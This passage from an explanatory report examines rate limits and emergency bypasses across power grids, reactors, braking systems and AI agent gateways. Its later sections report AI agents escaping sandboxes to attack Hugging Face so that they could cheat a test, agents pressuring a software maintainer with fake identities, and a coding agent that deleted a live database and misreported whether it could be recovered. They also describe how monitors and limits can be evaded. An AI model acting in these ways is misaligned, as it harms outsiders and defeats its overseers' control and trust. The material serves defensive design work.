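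One cause was how Spanish solar and wind farms handled reactive power, the power that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and most of these farms absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. A farm that absorbed 20 units at 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 at 50 megawatts, so a sudden cut in output pushed the voltage up. According to ENTSO-E, the output of plants without ramp limits sometimes changed about as abruptly as if someone had switched equipment on or off.

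POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
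| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Automatic protection against high voltage caused most of these disconnections. Each one removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and triggered the next disconnection. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Others disconnected without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

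Grid operators, meanwhile, had to correct the voltage manually. They can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the coils minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and could not reconnect them in time. Only about 20 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the last group in the table.

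EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and notes that automatic switching was not widespread in Spain. The review was paid for by the electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's role. However, ENTSO-E's panel reached the same conclusion about the slowness of manual switching.

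Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had planned for a shortage of power, when cutting demand helps. But too little demand tends to raise the voltage, and EPRI warns that load shedding can make an overvoltage worse. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the official finding that more rotating machinery would not have prevented the collapse either.

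### Spain's new ramp limits

Abrupt voltage changes appeared again in Spain in late September 2025, at the same moments as abrupt changes in power plants' output. According to the Spanish energy regulator (CNMC, 2025), the grid operator issued instructions on 1 October on the rate at which renewable, waste and cogeneration plants had to change their output when their schedules changed.

CNMC's *Resolución de 19 de enero de 2026* (2026) explains why the problem had grown within a year or two. There were many more plants with a fixed proportion of reactive power, and they had become very active in short-term markets. Negative prices and trading in quarter-hour blocks also encouraged sudden jumps in output.

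The operator's instruction covered only plants that were already technically able to follow a ramp under a 2020 order. Temporary rules from 20 October extended the ramp requirement to plants approved to provide a frequency-control service, even when they were not providing it. CNMC kept this requirement in January 2026 and will review it within a year. It thinks the best solution would combine ramps for every plant with voltage control that responds to the actual voltage, but owners of older plants would have to invest in new equipment.

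The early results are encouraging but don't prove much. The voltage became steadier, and the jumps seen in late September did not return in the following months. CNMC found no increase in the costs it monitored, but said the weather may have helped. Renewable companies objected that following the ramps would make them waste power without being paid for it.

These limits apply to planned changes in output. A ramp limit can't keep a plant connected when its own protection disconnects it.

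### Power swings from AI data centres

Large data centres can disturb a power grid when their demand changes quickly. Thousands of chips training an AI model often calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, so the data centre's demand can rise and fall every few seconds. Operators can smooth these swings with batteries or by giving idle chips throwaway work, though the extra work uses more electricity.

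Data centres can also disconnect from the grid almost at once. In July 2024, automatic equipment repeatedly reconnected a faulty power line in northern Virginia, and each attempt caused a dip in voltage. Many data centres had backup systems that counted the dips and switched the centres to their own power after three in a minute. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to an incident review by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids.

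NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that sudden load reductions and oscillations happen in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". NERC had already issued an alert in May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which recommends seven actions. It advises grid planners to collect each data centre's maximum ramp rates, up and down, in megawatts a minute. None of the actions caps those rates, and there is no penalty for ignoring the alert.

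Even a cap in megawatts per minute could fail to limit the swings in power demand from AI training. If demand rises by 100 megawatts and falls back every two seconds, the net change over a minute is zero.

Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported in October that NERC's proposed binding standards had passed their final ballot. They would cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, up from 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts in NERC's draft definition in May. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC and PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November.

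PJM's proposal includes ride-through rules, which require a facility to stay connected during a brief disturbance. The rules are meant to guard against incidents like one on 22 July 2026, according to the filing as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Texas already has such rules, which its regulator approved in July (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Ride-through rules limit when a facility can disconnect to protect itself, because disconnecting can endanger the grid.

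### Reactor trips and emergency braking

In many American pressurised-water reactors, motors move the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, at most 72 steps a minute. Each step is five-eighths of an inch, so pushing the rods in 12 feet takes more than three minutes. In an emergency, a reactor trip cuts the electricity to the magnets that hold the rods, and they fall into the core in two or three seconds. The trip does not use the motors or the program that controls them, and a power failure also releases the rods. Plants typically have four sensors for an important measurement and trip when two of them agree, so one faulty sensor cannot cause or prevent a trip.

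Inserting control rods is normally safe, but that depends on the reactor's design. At Chernobyl in 1986, the rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When operators pressed the emergency button, the graphite moved into the bottom of the core first and briefly strengthened the reaction there.

Cars similarly separate routine braking from emergency braking. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, commonly brakes at no more than about 3.5 m/s² at motorway speed. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 m/s takes 129 metres to stop. Automatic emergency braking can use nearly all of the tyres' grip, and at 8 m/s² the same car stops in 56 metres.

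A 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with collision warning and automatic braking ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as similar cars without either. Cars with only the warning did so 27% less often. The study used data from real crashes, so differences between the drivers may account for some of the effect.

False activations are harder to measure. In February 2022, American regulators opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason. Complaints are unverified, and many drivers never file one, so the count doesn't give a reliable rate. Braking hard when the road ahead is clear can cause a crash if another car is close behind. The American rule on emergency braking, issued in 2024, therefore requires tests for false activations as well, in which the car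 is driven over a steel plate and between two parked cars.

### Asymmetric limits and the safe direction

An asymmetric rate limiter allows faster change in one direction than the other. It might let a boiler raise its output by 2 percentage points a minute but cut it by 10.

A limit that lets output fall quickly but rise slowly distorts a fluctuating command. Suppose a noisy sensor makes the command switch between 50% and 60% every minute. The output falls to 50% in one minute, rises only to 52% in the next, then falls again. It averages 51%, although the command averages 55%. The boiler is safe from overheating, but the building may be cold.

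The larger problem is that the designer has to know beforehand which direction is safe. Disconnecting is usually safe for the owner of a power station, because the grid can't damage a disconnected generator. But whether it is safe for the grid depends on what is happening elsewhere. If power is short, every generator that disconnects makes the frequency fall faster.

Britain had this problem on 9 August 2019, when the grid lost a large wind farm and part of a gas power station after a lightning strike. Many small generators were set to disconnect if the frequency changed by more than 0.125 Hz a second. The setting was meant to detect when a generator and a small section of the grid had been cut off from the rest, because a generator still running there could endanger repair workers. But a large loss of generation elsewhere can also change the frequency that fast, and hundreds of megawatts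 of small generation disconnected when the grid needed it. UKERC notes that over a million customers lost power.

In the earlier example, the frequency fell at 0.25 Hz a second, twice that old threshold. If this had caused another 0.5 gigawatts of small generators to disconnect, the missing power would have risen to 2.5 gigawatts and the frequency would have fallen at 0.31 Hz a second.

Batteries can correct grid frequency at full speed because the measurement shows which direction is safe. They discharge when the frequency is low and charge when it is high. High voltage at a solar farm is harder to handle. Staying connected can damage the farm if the voltage is too high, but disconnecting may push the voltage higher for everyone else on the grid. Ride-through rules settle this in advance by specifying how long a plant must stay connected at each voltage. Where no available measurement shows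 which direction is safe, a fast automatic action could make the emergency worse.

### What a bypass needs

A protective function that is exempt from the speed limit can also be used to evade it. If the main controller can signal an emergency, a fault could make it do so whenever its commands are too fast. The bypass input on Rockwell's limiter has this weakness.

The emergency bypass needs its own sensors. Otherwise, a single false reading could cause errors in both the controller and the function meant to protect against it. A grid battery, for example, can measure the frequency at its own connection instead of waiting for a control room to report it.

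The emergency bypass should also allow very few actions. The thermal cut-out can only turn the heating off, so a controller that triggers it by overheating the water gains no new capabilities. If the bypass let the controller run at full speed during an emergency, the controller could escape the speed limit by overheating the water.

Finally, engineers need to set the trigger in advance, at a level outside the range of normal operation, and keep it where the controller can't change it. They also have to decide how the emergency action ends. If all the batteries in the example stopped supplying power at the same instant, the grid would lose 2 gigawatts again, so the batteries should reduce their output gradually while slower power stations take over.

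These precautions keep a bypass from defeating the speed limit, but they don't ensure that the bypass takes the right action. A plant's overvoltage protection can have its own sensor, a single action and a fixed trigger, and still help spread a blackout. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that the European panel wants a review of protection settings and stronger ride-through requirements, especially for small generators. Engineers setting the trigger have to consider its effect on the whole grid as well as on the plant.

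## How limits on AI agents' actions are built

An AI agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as one to move $200 between two accounts. The language model writes the request and a separate program carries it out, so developers can put a gateway between the two. The gateway checks each request against its rules and counters, then allows it, delays it, refuses it or refers it to a person. The gateway runs separately from the model, so the model can't change the gateway's counters.

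AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway of this kind with its AgentCore platform for running agents. The gateway intercepts the traffic between agents and tools and checks every request against the owner's rules, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). For such checks, *AgentWall* reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision, while tool calls typically take tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

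If a gateway queues excess calls, a call that was right when the agent made it may be wrong by the time it runs. Refusing the call avoids this, but the agent may try again. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends showing the model any error from a tool so that it can correct its request. If the only problem is that the agent acted too fast, the error should include the time when it may next act.

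Designers also have to decide whether refused calls count toward the limit. AWS's gateway applies rate limits before its other rules, according to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, so a call that those rules refuse still uses part of the allowance. An agent that keeps retrying a forbidden call could use up the allowance it needs for permitted ones.

### Windows and token buckets

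The simplest way to count requests is with a fixed window, in which the counter returns to zero at set times. *Rate limiting*, by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives the example of a limit of ten requests per ten minutes, starting at 12:00. Because the counter resets at 12:10, an agent could make ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11, for a total of 20 in about two minutes. Kong's *Rate limiting window types* describes a shorter burst, in which a limit of ten requests a minute allows 20 in two seconds.

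A sliding window prevents this by counting the requests in the ten minutes before each new one. At 12:11 the ten requests from 12:09 still count, so the agent has to wait until 12:19. The gateway must store the time of every recent request instead of a single count.

A third method is the token bucket, which RapidDev's *How to rate-limit MCP tool calls* recommends for agents. (These tokens are permits, and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that language models process.) The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains ρ tokens a minute until it is full. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the agent has to wait. In any period of T minutes, the agent can use at most the b tokens that were there at the start and the ρT tokens that arrive during the period, so it can take at most

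b + ρT

actions. The next table compares four limits that all allow an average of one action a minute in the long run.

| Limit | Most actions in 2 minutes | Most actions in 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 10 per 10 minutes | 20 | 60 |
| Sliding window, 10 per 10 minutes | 10 | 50 |
| Token bucket, b = 10, ρ = 1 a minute | 12 | 55 |
| Token bucket, b = 1, ρ = 1 a minute | 3 | 46 |

The fixed window allows 60 actions in 45 minutes because that period can overlap six windows. The last bucket keeps actions at least a minute apart, much as the thermostat in the first section kept a heat pump's starts 20 minutes apart.

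Agents often make several calls at once, so a cap can fail if the gateway counts only completed calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a cap of $5,000. If the gateway adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when it checks each request, so all three go through. If it adds up requests as they arrive, it refuses the third.

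A cool-down rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* seems to have a similar gap. It forbids a transfer if another was completed within the last minute, but two transfers requested together would both pass because neither has been completed yet. AWS doesn't have the rule check for requests instead because the current request would match itself, and the rule would block every transfer. A sliding window that allows one request a minute, including the current one, avoids both problems.

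### From a number of actions to a loss

Suppose each wrong action costs at most L, the owner can tolerate a total loss of M, and a person needs T minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. The worst possible loss is the largest number of actions times L, so the limit must satisfy

(b + ρT) × L ≤ M

This is the warehouse bound from earlier with an extra term for the burst. A full bucket lets the agent cause a loss of bL immediately, and only the rest of the margin is left for the response time. Solving for the refill rate gives

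ρ ≤ (M/L − b) ÷ T

For example, an agent issues refunds of at most $50 each. The company can tolerate a loss of $1,000, and its staff need 45 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, so the agent may issue at most 20 refunds in that time. If the bucket holds 2 tokens, 18 are left for the refill, which can be 0.4 tokens a minute, or 24 refunds an hour. A bucket of 11 would handle a sudden rush of customers better but would leave only 9 tokens for the refill, or 12 refunds an hour. A bucket of 20 would leave no tokens for the refill.

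None of the four limits in the table is strict enough for this company. Even the last one, one refund a minute, allows 46 refunds, a loss of $2,300.

L has to be the worst loss from one action, because an average would hide a single refund of $10,000. The $50 ceiling on each refund is a magnitude limit, and the calculation fails without it. Some losses grow after the action is over. A message that discloses a password does more damage the longer the password works, so L has to include all the damage that might occur until someone changes the password.

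If a fault ran unnoticed for an eight-hour night, the bucket of 2 would allow 194 refunds, or $9,700. A cumulative limit of 60 refunds a day would cap the loss at $3,000 a day.

### Why ordinary service limits don't limit harm

Most rate limits in software are meant to manage demand and costs. Microsoft says those on the AI gateway in Azure Databricks, a data platform, are used "to manage capacity and costs", and AWS recommends its own for managing traffic and quality of service. Counting every request equally makes sense for these purposes. On AWS's gateway, a request that takes 50 milliseconds and one that takes 90 seconds each use one unit of the allowance.

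The same counter also counts reading a file the same as deleting one. In one of AWS's examples, a basic user may make 20 requests a minute, or about 900 in 45 minutes. A coding agent might reasonably read 900 files in that time, but 900 deletions could destroy the project it was working on. If the limit were low enough to keep the damage from deletions tolerable, the agent couldn't read enough files to be useful.

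The owner can set a lower limit for the deletion tool alone. However, the gateway's rate limits use windows of a second or a minute, according to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. If rates have to be whole numbers, as in all of AWS's examples, the lowest limit above zero is one a minute, which is more than twice what the refund company could tolerate.

Service limits also tend to fail in an unsafe way. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, the gateway lets requests through if the rate-limiting service is unavailable, and AWS warns customers not to rely solely on rate limits for security. Letting requests through makes sense when the aim is to keep a service running. A limit on harm should refuse risky actions when the counter is down, just as a reactor's control rods fall when the power fails, though it could still allow harmless reads.

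Ordinary limits do help prevent one kind of harm, a large bill. AWS gives the example of an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool all night. AWS's gateway can cap requests, the amount of text a model processes and the number of open connections, because a retry loop, a long calculation and a long research session each use up a different resource. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a budget in dollars, based on the price of each model request. This budget limits what a customer pays for AI, but not what the agent spends or destroys with its tools.

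### Weights and separate budgets

Designers can make the count reflect harm by giving each action a weight in points. If a bucket holds up to 100 points and gains 2 points a minute, an agent can use at most 190 points in 45 minutes.

| Action | Points | Most in 45 minutes, if the agent does nothing else with a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary file | 0 | No limit |
| Edit a file that has a backup | 1 | 190 |
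| Send a message outside the company | 10 | 19 |
| Delete a file that has no backup | 50 | 3 |

If each point stands for up to $10 of possible loss, the agent can cause at most $1,900 of harm in 45 minutes, whatever mixture of actions it chooses. The weights are hard to choose because nobody knows the exact cost of, for example, a bad message to a customer, and the $1,900 figure is only as accurate as those estimates.

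A shared bucket also lets one kind of work block another. An agent that had just edited 100 files would have no points left for an urgent message. Separate budgets for deletions, payments and outgoing messages avoid this, but the losses they allow add up. A company that can tolerate losing $1,000 in total could allow $500 for payments, $300 for deletions and $200 for messages. If it allowed $1,000 for each, a faulty agent could cost it $3,000.

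A running total limits payments better than a count does. AWS points out that an agent can place a series of orders that each fall below the amount at which a person must approve them. One of its sample rules adds up all the transfers requested in the last five minutes and refuses any that would bring the total to 3,000, so it would allow two transfers of 1,000 in that time and refuse a third. But an agent that kept just under the limit could still transfer almost 27,000 in 45 minutes. Another AWS sample sets a limit of 60,000 over 24 hours, and an owner would probably want limits over both short and long periods.

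A limit on messages may need to count different recipients rather than messages, because one message to each of ten customers may disclose something to ten people, while ten messages to one customer are a nuisance. Dogwood, the language AWS uses for these rules, can count the different values in a window as well as the calls, according to InfoQ. A single call may also email 5,000 addresses or delete a whole folder. The rule then has to add up the recipients or files, which is possible only if the request states how many there are.

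The gateway's owner should set the weights, because a tool's own description may be wrong or deliberately misleading. Under the Model Context Protocol, tools can carry annotations about how they behave, but an agent's software must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tool described as only reading files should not automatically get a weight of zero.

Some tools can't have a single weight. A tool that runs typed commands can list a folder or erase a disk, so the gateway has to examine each command. *AgentWall* tested this with 14 sample actions, and its software made the expected decision on 13. In the other case, it blocked a command to delete one temporary folder instead of sending it to a person for approval. It did so because the command began with the same text as one that deletes everything on the computer. That error was harmless, but text matching could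 also miss a deletion worded in an unfamiliar way, and 14 tests provide little evidence of how often this would happen.

### Waiting periods and automatic pauses

A rate limit lets the first harmful action through immediately. For an irreversible action, the gateway can instead hold the request for a fixed time and notify someone who can cancel it. AWS's cool-down rule is a minimum dwell time, so it still lets the first transfer through immediately and delays only the next one.

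The waiting period has to be longer than staff could plausibly take to respond. If an agent requests the deletion of customer records at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 24-hour wait ends on Saturday evening, when the office may be empty. A 72-hour wait would give staff most of Monday to notice the request.

The agent also has to be told that the deletion hasn't happened yet. Otherwise it may take steps that only work if the records are gone. Alternatively, the system can hide the records at once and erase them three days later. A mistaken deletion still disrupts work, but staff can reverse it during those three days.

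An agent whose actions are subject to a waiting period still needs a limit on how often it can act. If it requests 200 deletions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, somebody has to spend an hour and 40 minutes a day reviewing them. If nobody does, any harmful deletions still go through once the waiting period ends.

An automatic pause is faster because it does not wait for a person. Suppose the refund agent normally issues about four refunds an hour, and the gateway pauses it when it requests a seventh within 15 minutes. With the bucket of 2 tokens and a refill of 0.4 a minute, a fault that issued refunds as fast as the limit allowed would reach its seventh request after 12.5 minutes. The company would lose $300 instead of $1,000. A fault that issued only five refunds every 15 minutes would never trigger the pause, so the company would still need the slower limit based on how long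 its staff take to respond.

A limit can also pause an agent by mistake. If a faulty batch of products led 20 customers to ask for refunds within ten minutes, the agent would be right to pay them, but the pause would stop it. The customers would then have to wait until someone checked the agent and restarted it, as European rules require for a trading program that has repeated itself too often.

Conditions other than the speed of an agent's actions can also trigger a limit. One AWS sample rule blocks a sensitive action after an earlier denial. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) also describes automatically tightening an agent's permissions when it works without human involvement. This makes sense because people are likely to take longer to respond when nobody is following the work.

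### Counting all copies together

If a company runs 50 copies of the refund agent, each with its own bucket, together they can issue 1,000 refunds in 45 minutes, costing the company $50,000. This could easily happen because the copies share a model and instructions, so a misleading change to the refund policy would affect them all at once. If their faults were unrelated, a limit on each copy would usually be enough.

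With one shared bucket, the loss stays at $1,000, but the 50 copies together can issue only 24 refunds an hour, or about one per copy every two hours. Adding more copies doesn't raise that limit. To raise it, the company has to accept a larger loss, reduce the maximum refund or respond faster. If it could stop all the copies within 5 minutes instead of 45, the shared limit could rise to 216 refunds an hour.

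Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. If each agent took one action a minute, together they would take 500 a second, or 1.35 million in 45 minutes. That estimate is close to Anthropic's own figures, since the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, an average of over 370 a second.

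People can't check actions at that rate. Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check every action before it happens, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in the month, which is one every two minutes. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to a person. These monitors assess what agents are doing and don't count actions against a limit, although Anthropic says they are also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

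A practical design has one limit for each agent and another for all of them together. AWS describes this arrangement for human users, where a group may make 100 requests a minute and each member at most 20, and a request must satisfy both limits. The individual limit stops one user from taking the whole allowance, and the group limit stays the same however many users there are.

A group limit works only if the gateway can identify which requests belong together. On AWS's gateway, an agent can act under its own identity or that of the person who started it. Limits on users do not apply to an agent acting under its own identity, and AWS advises adding limits for the agent itself. AWS also lets the owner give each identity its own allowance automatically, which would be the wrong setting for copies of an agent that share a budget.

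Counting by session creates a similar gap. AWS's running totals and cool-downs apply only within a single session. The caller chooses the session's identifier, so it can reset the count by starting a new session. AWS warns that these rules are not a hard limit on a determined caller. Even if no caller is trying to avoid the limit, 50 copies of an agent in 50 sessions get 50 separate budgets.

A shared count also has to be the same on every machine that enforces it. If five gateway servers each allow 20 refunds without comparing their totals, the company's actual limit is 100. A central counter solves this, but every risky action then depends on a connection to it.

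### What platforms and standards offered in 2026

Several large platforms offered limits for agents in 2026, although most counted requests or costs. AWS added rate limits to its gateway on 6 August, according to Kamino's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* (2026). AWS also released its temporal policies, the rules that take an agent's earlier actions into account. Kong's software for managing traffic between programs counts requests separately for each authenticated customer, according to the company's *Rate Limiting Policy*. Without authentication, it counts by internet address, so copies of an agent share a limit only if they run behind the same address.

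| Product | What it can limit | What shares a count |
|---|---|---|
| AWS rate limits | Requests, text processed, connections | A user, group, tool, model or other category the owner chooses |
| AWS temporal policies | Number of calls, running totals, order of actions | One session |
| Cloudflare | Requests | All traffic through one gateway |
| Kong | Requests | One authenticated customer or internet address |
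| Microsoft (Azure Databricks) | Requests, text processed | All traffic to one endpoint, or a narrower category |

Of these, the temporal policies come closest to a limit on harm, but they have drawbacks. InfoQ reports that checks can take longer as the record of past actions grows. Owners also can't analyse these policies with the automated reasoning tools that work on AWS's simpler rules. AWS has published a free version of Dogwood, but only for testing. Anyone who wants to use it in production has to build a reliable record of events, with trustworthy times and proof of who made each request.

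The Model Context Protocol's specification of 28 July 2026 requires servers that provide tools to limit how often agents call those tools. It does not set a specific limit, and the requirement applies to each server separately, so an agent connected to ten servers has ten separate limits. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the agent's software ask the user to confirm sensitive operations.

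The same revision removed sessions from the Model Context Protocol, according to its *Key Changes* (2026), so a server now has to group an agent's calls by something other than a session, such as the caller's verified identity. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, requests must also name the operation in a header, a label that gateways can read without opening the message. A gateway can therefore count calls to a deletion tool separately from calls to a reading tool. It still has to open the message to find the amount of a payment, unless the server has arranged for the amount to appear in a header too.

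## How far speed limits would reduce harm from AI agents

The refund company in the previous section can calculate its worst loss because every refund goes through one gateway and is at most $50. The calculation is much harder for an agent that writes software or looks for weaknesses in networks. A speed limit on such an agent is worth having if the agent acts faster than people can intervene, the harm grows with the number of actions, someone or something is watching during the time gained, and the delay does less harm than it prevents. Incidents in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on each of these four conditions.

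### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

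The technical report by OpenAI gives the following times, in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an earlier message board, and they let the test continue |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data to an agent |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face's private source code |
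| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to the attack |

The agents took 44 hours to get from the first internal data to the source code. OpenAI's staff began to stop the tests 205 hours after the agents reached that first data, by which time the attack had been over for six days. Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

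People were also too slow after the alert on 19 July. In the five and a half hours before staff began to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems and created an administrator account there.

The agents acted too fast for the people in charge of them to keep up, but mainly because there were so many agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. If 700 agents caused them over two days, each agent caused about 24 on average, or one every two hours. The records leave out what the agents did in their own sandboxes, but even ten times as many events would be only one per agent every 12 minutes.

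A limit of one action a minute on each agent would therefore have done very little. A limit of one action a minute shared by all the agents would have allowed 12,300 actions in 205 hours, which is not far below the number Hugging Face recorded. OpenAI would have needed a shared limit of one action an hour to keep the total to about 200.

No useful test could run at that rate if the limit covered everything the agents did. But the agents didn't need to contact Hugging Face at all, so the right limit on that action was zero. OpenAI's controls already blocked direct access to the internet, but the agents found a route that the block didn't cover. A rate limiter on the blocked route would not have slowed them, because they weren't using that route.

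A cap on requests might have helped at the internal service from which the agents downloaded software packages, which they also used to exchange messages and reach the internet. An agent working on one task probably needs few packages, so the cap could have been low. The agents' traffic made the service unavailable late on 4 July, a week before the attack, and an automatic pause at a lower volume would have drawn attention sooner. But attention alone was not enough to prevent the attack. Staff who investigated the outage found that someone or something had taken control of the service, yet they rebuilt it and the tests resumed on 7 July.

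A limit that made the attack ten times slower would probably have brought much less than a tenfold gain, because slower misbehaviour can take longer to discover, as with the slow drift in the warehouse. The agents would have needed 18 days to get from the first data to the source code, and OpenAI's alert came after eight days. But the limit would also have slowed the agents inside OpenAI's own systems that set off the alert, so the alert might have come later. Hugging Face would also have had fewer suspicious events to notice each day.

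A speed limit would have helped more if each agent also had a deadline, because an agent working at a tenth of the speed gets only a tenth as much done by the same deadline. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

### When one action is enough

At Hugging Face, harm grew with the agents' activity. METR found that the agents reached results together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. According to OpenAI, the longer an agent could work on its task, the more likely it was to join the message board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

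This suggests that a cumulative limit, which ends an agent's work on a task after a set amount of effort, could have prevented more harm than a speed limit. It would also have ended some long attempts that were about to succeed, which is a drawback when a test is meant to find the most a model can do.

Counting would have helped much less in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later the same month. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and gave the agents internet access to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

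AISI's researchers reviewed more than 212,000 messages from the 122 runs, according to the security company NeuralTrust. That is about one unsanctioned action per 11,000 messages, although a single action on AISI's list may have taken many messages. The average run had about 1,700 messages, and the average affected run had two unsanctioned actions. Counting messages would not have identified those two actions. Halving the agents' activity might have halved the number of unsanctioned actions, or it might have removed only harmless steps.

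A separate limit on publishing or sending anything outside AISI would have worked better. The agents needed the internet only for downloads, so that limit could have been zero. In both incidents, sorting actions by what they could do to outsiders would have mattered more than limiting their rate.

Deletions are the clearest case of harm from a single action. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, as Replit's chief executive confirmed. Even a limit of one action an hour would have allowed the deletion, so it matters little that the time until the customer discovered it is less well documented than the times in the Hugging Face attack. The customer restored the data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible. In *The Perils of Agency*, an IBM developer described an IT agent that security staff had flagged for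 trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything on a computer's disk.

*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to work out when speed matters. For each harmful sequence of actions, it marks the first step at which the risk is visible and the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm. The time available to a person is the number of steps between those two points multiplied by the time each step takes. If the points are six steps apart, a person has six seconds to stop an agent that takes one step a second, or six minutes if the agent is limited to one step a minute.

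Slowing an agent down doesn't give a person time to stop a sudden deletion, because the risk becomes visible only at the last step where someone could prevent it. Either the gateway has to hold the deletion before it runs, as in the 72-hour wait in the previous section, or the owner needs a backup that the agent can't reach.

### Whether anyone uses the extra time

OpenAI had weeks to act before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. After the alert on 27 June, the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The attack began two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

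A speed limit might have stretched those two weeks to two months. It would not have changed the decision to continue, because the staff already knew about the message board and didn't think it was serious enough to justify stopping.

Nearly all of AISI's delay in stopping the unsanctioned actions was in detecting them. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI learned of them only when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th. Staff then ended every run within an hour.

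One remedy is to make a person approve each risky action before it runs, so that the agent can't get ahead of its supervisor. But people who approve hundreds of requests a day get tired and start to approve without reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A program gives each action a risk score and either allows it or sends it to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. If the reviewer can handle 25 reviews before tiring, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

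| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

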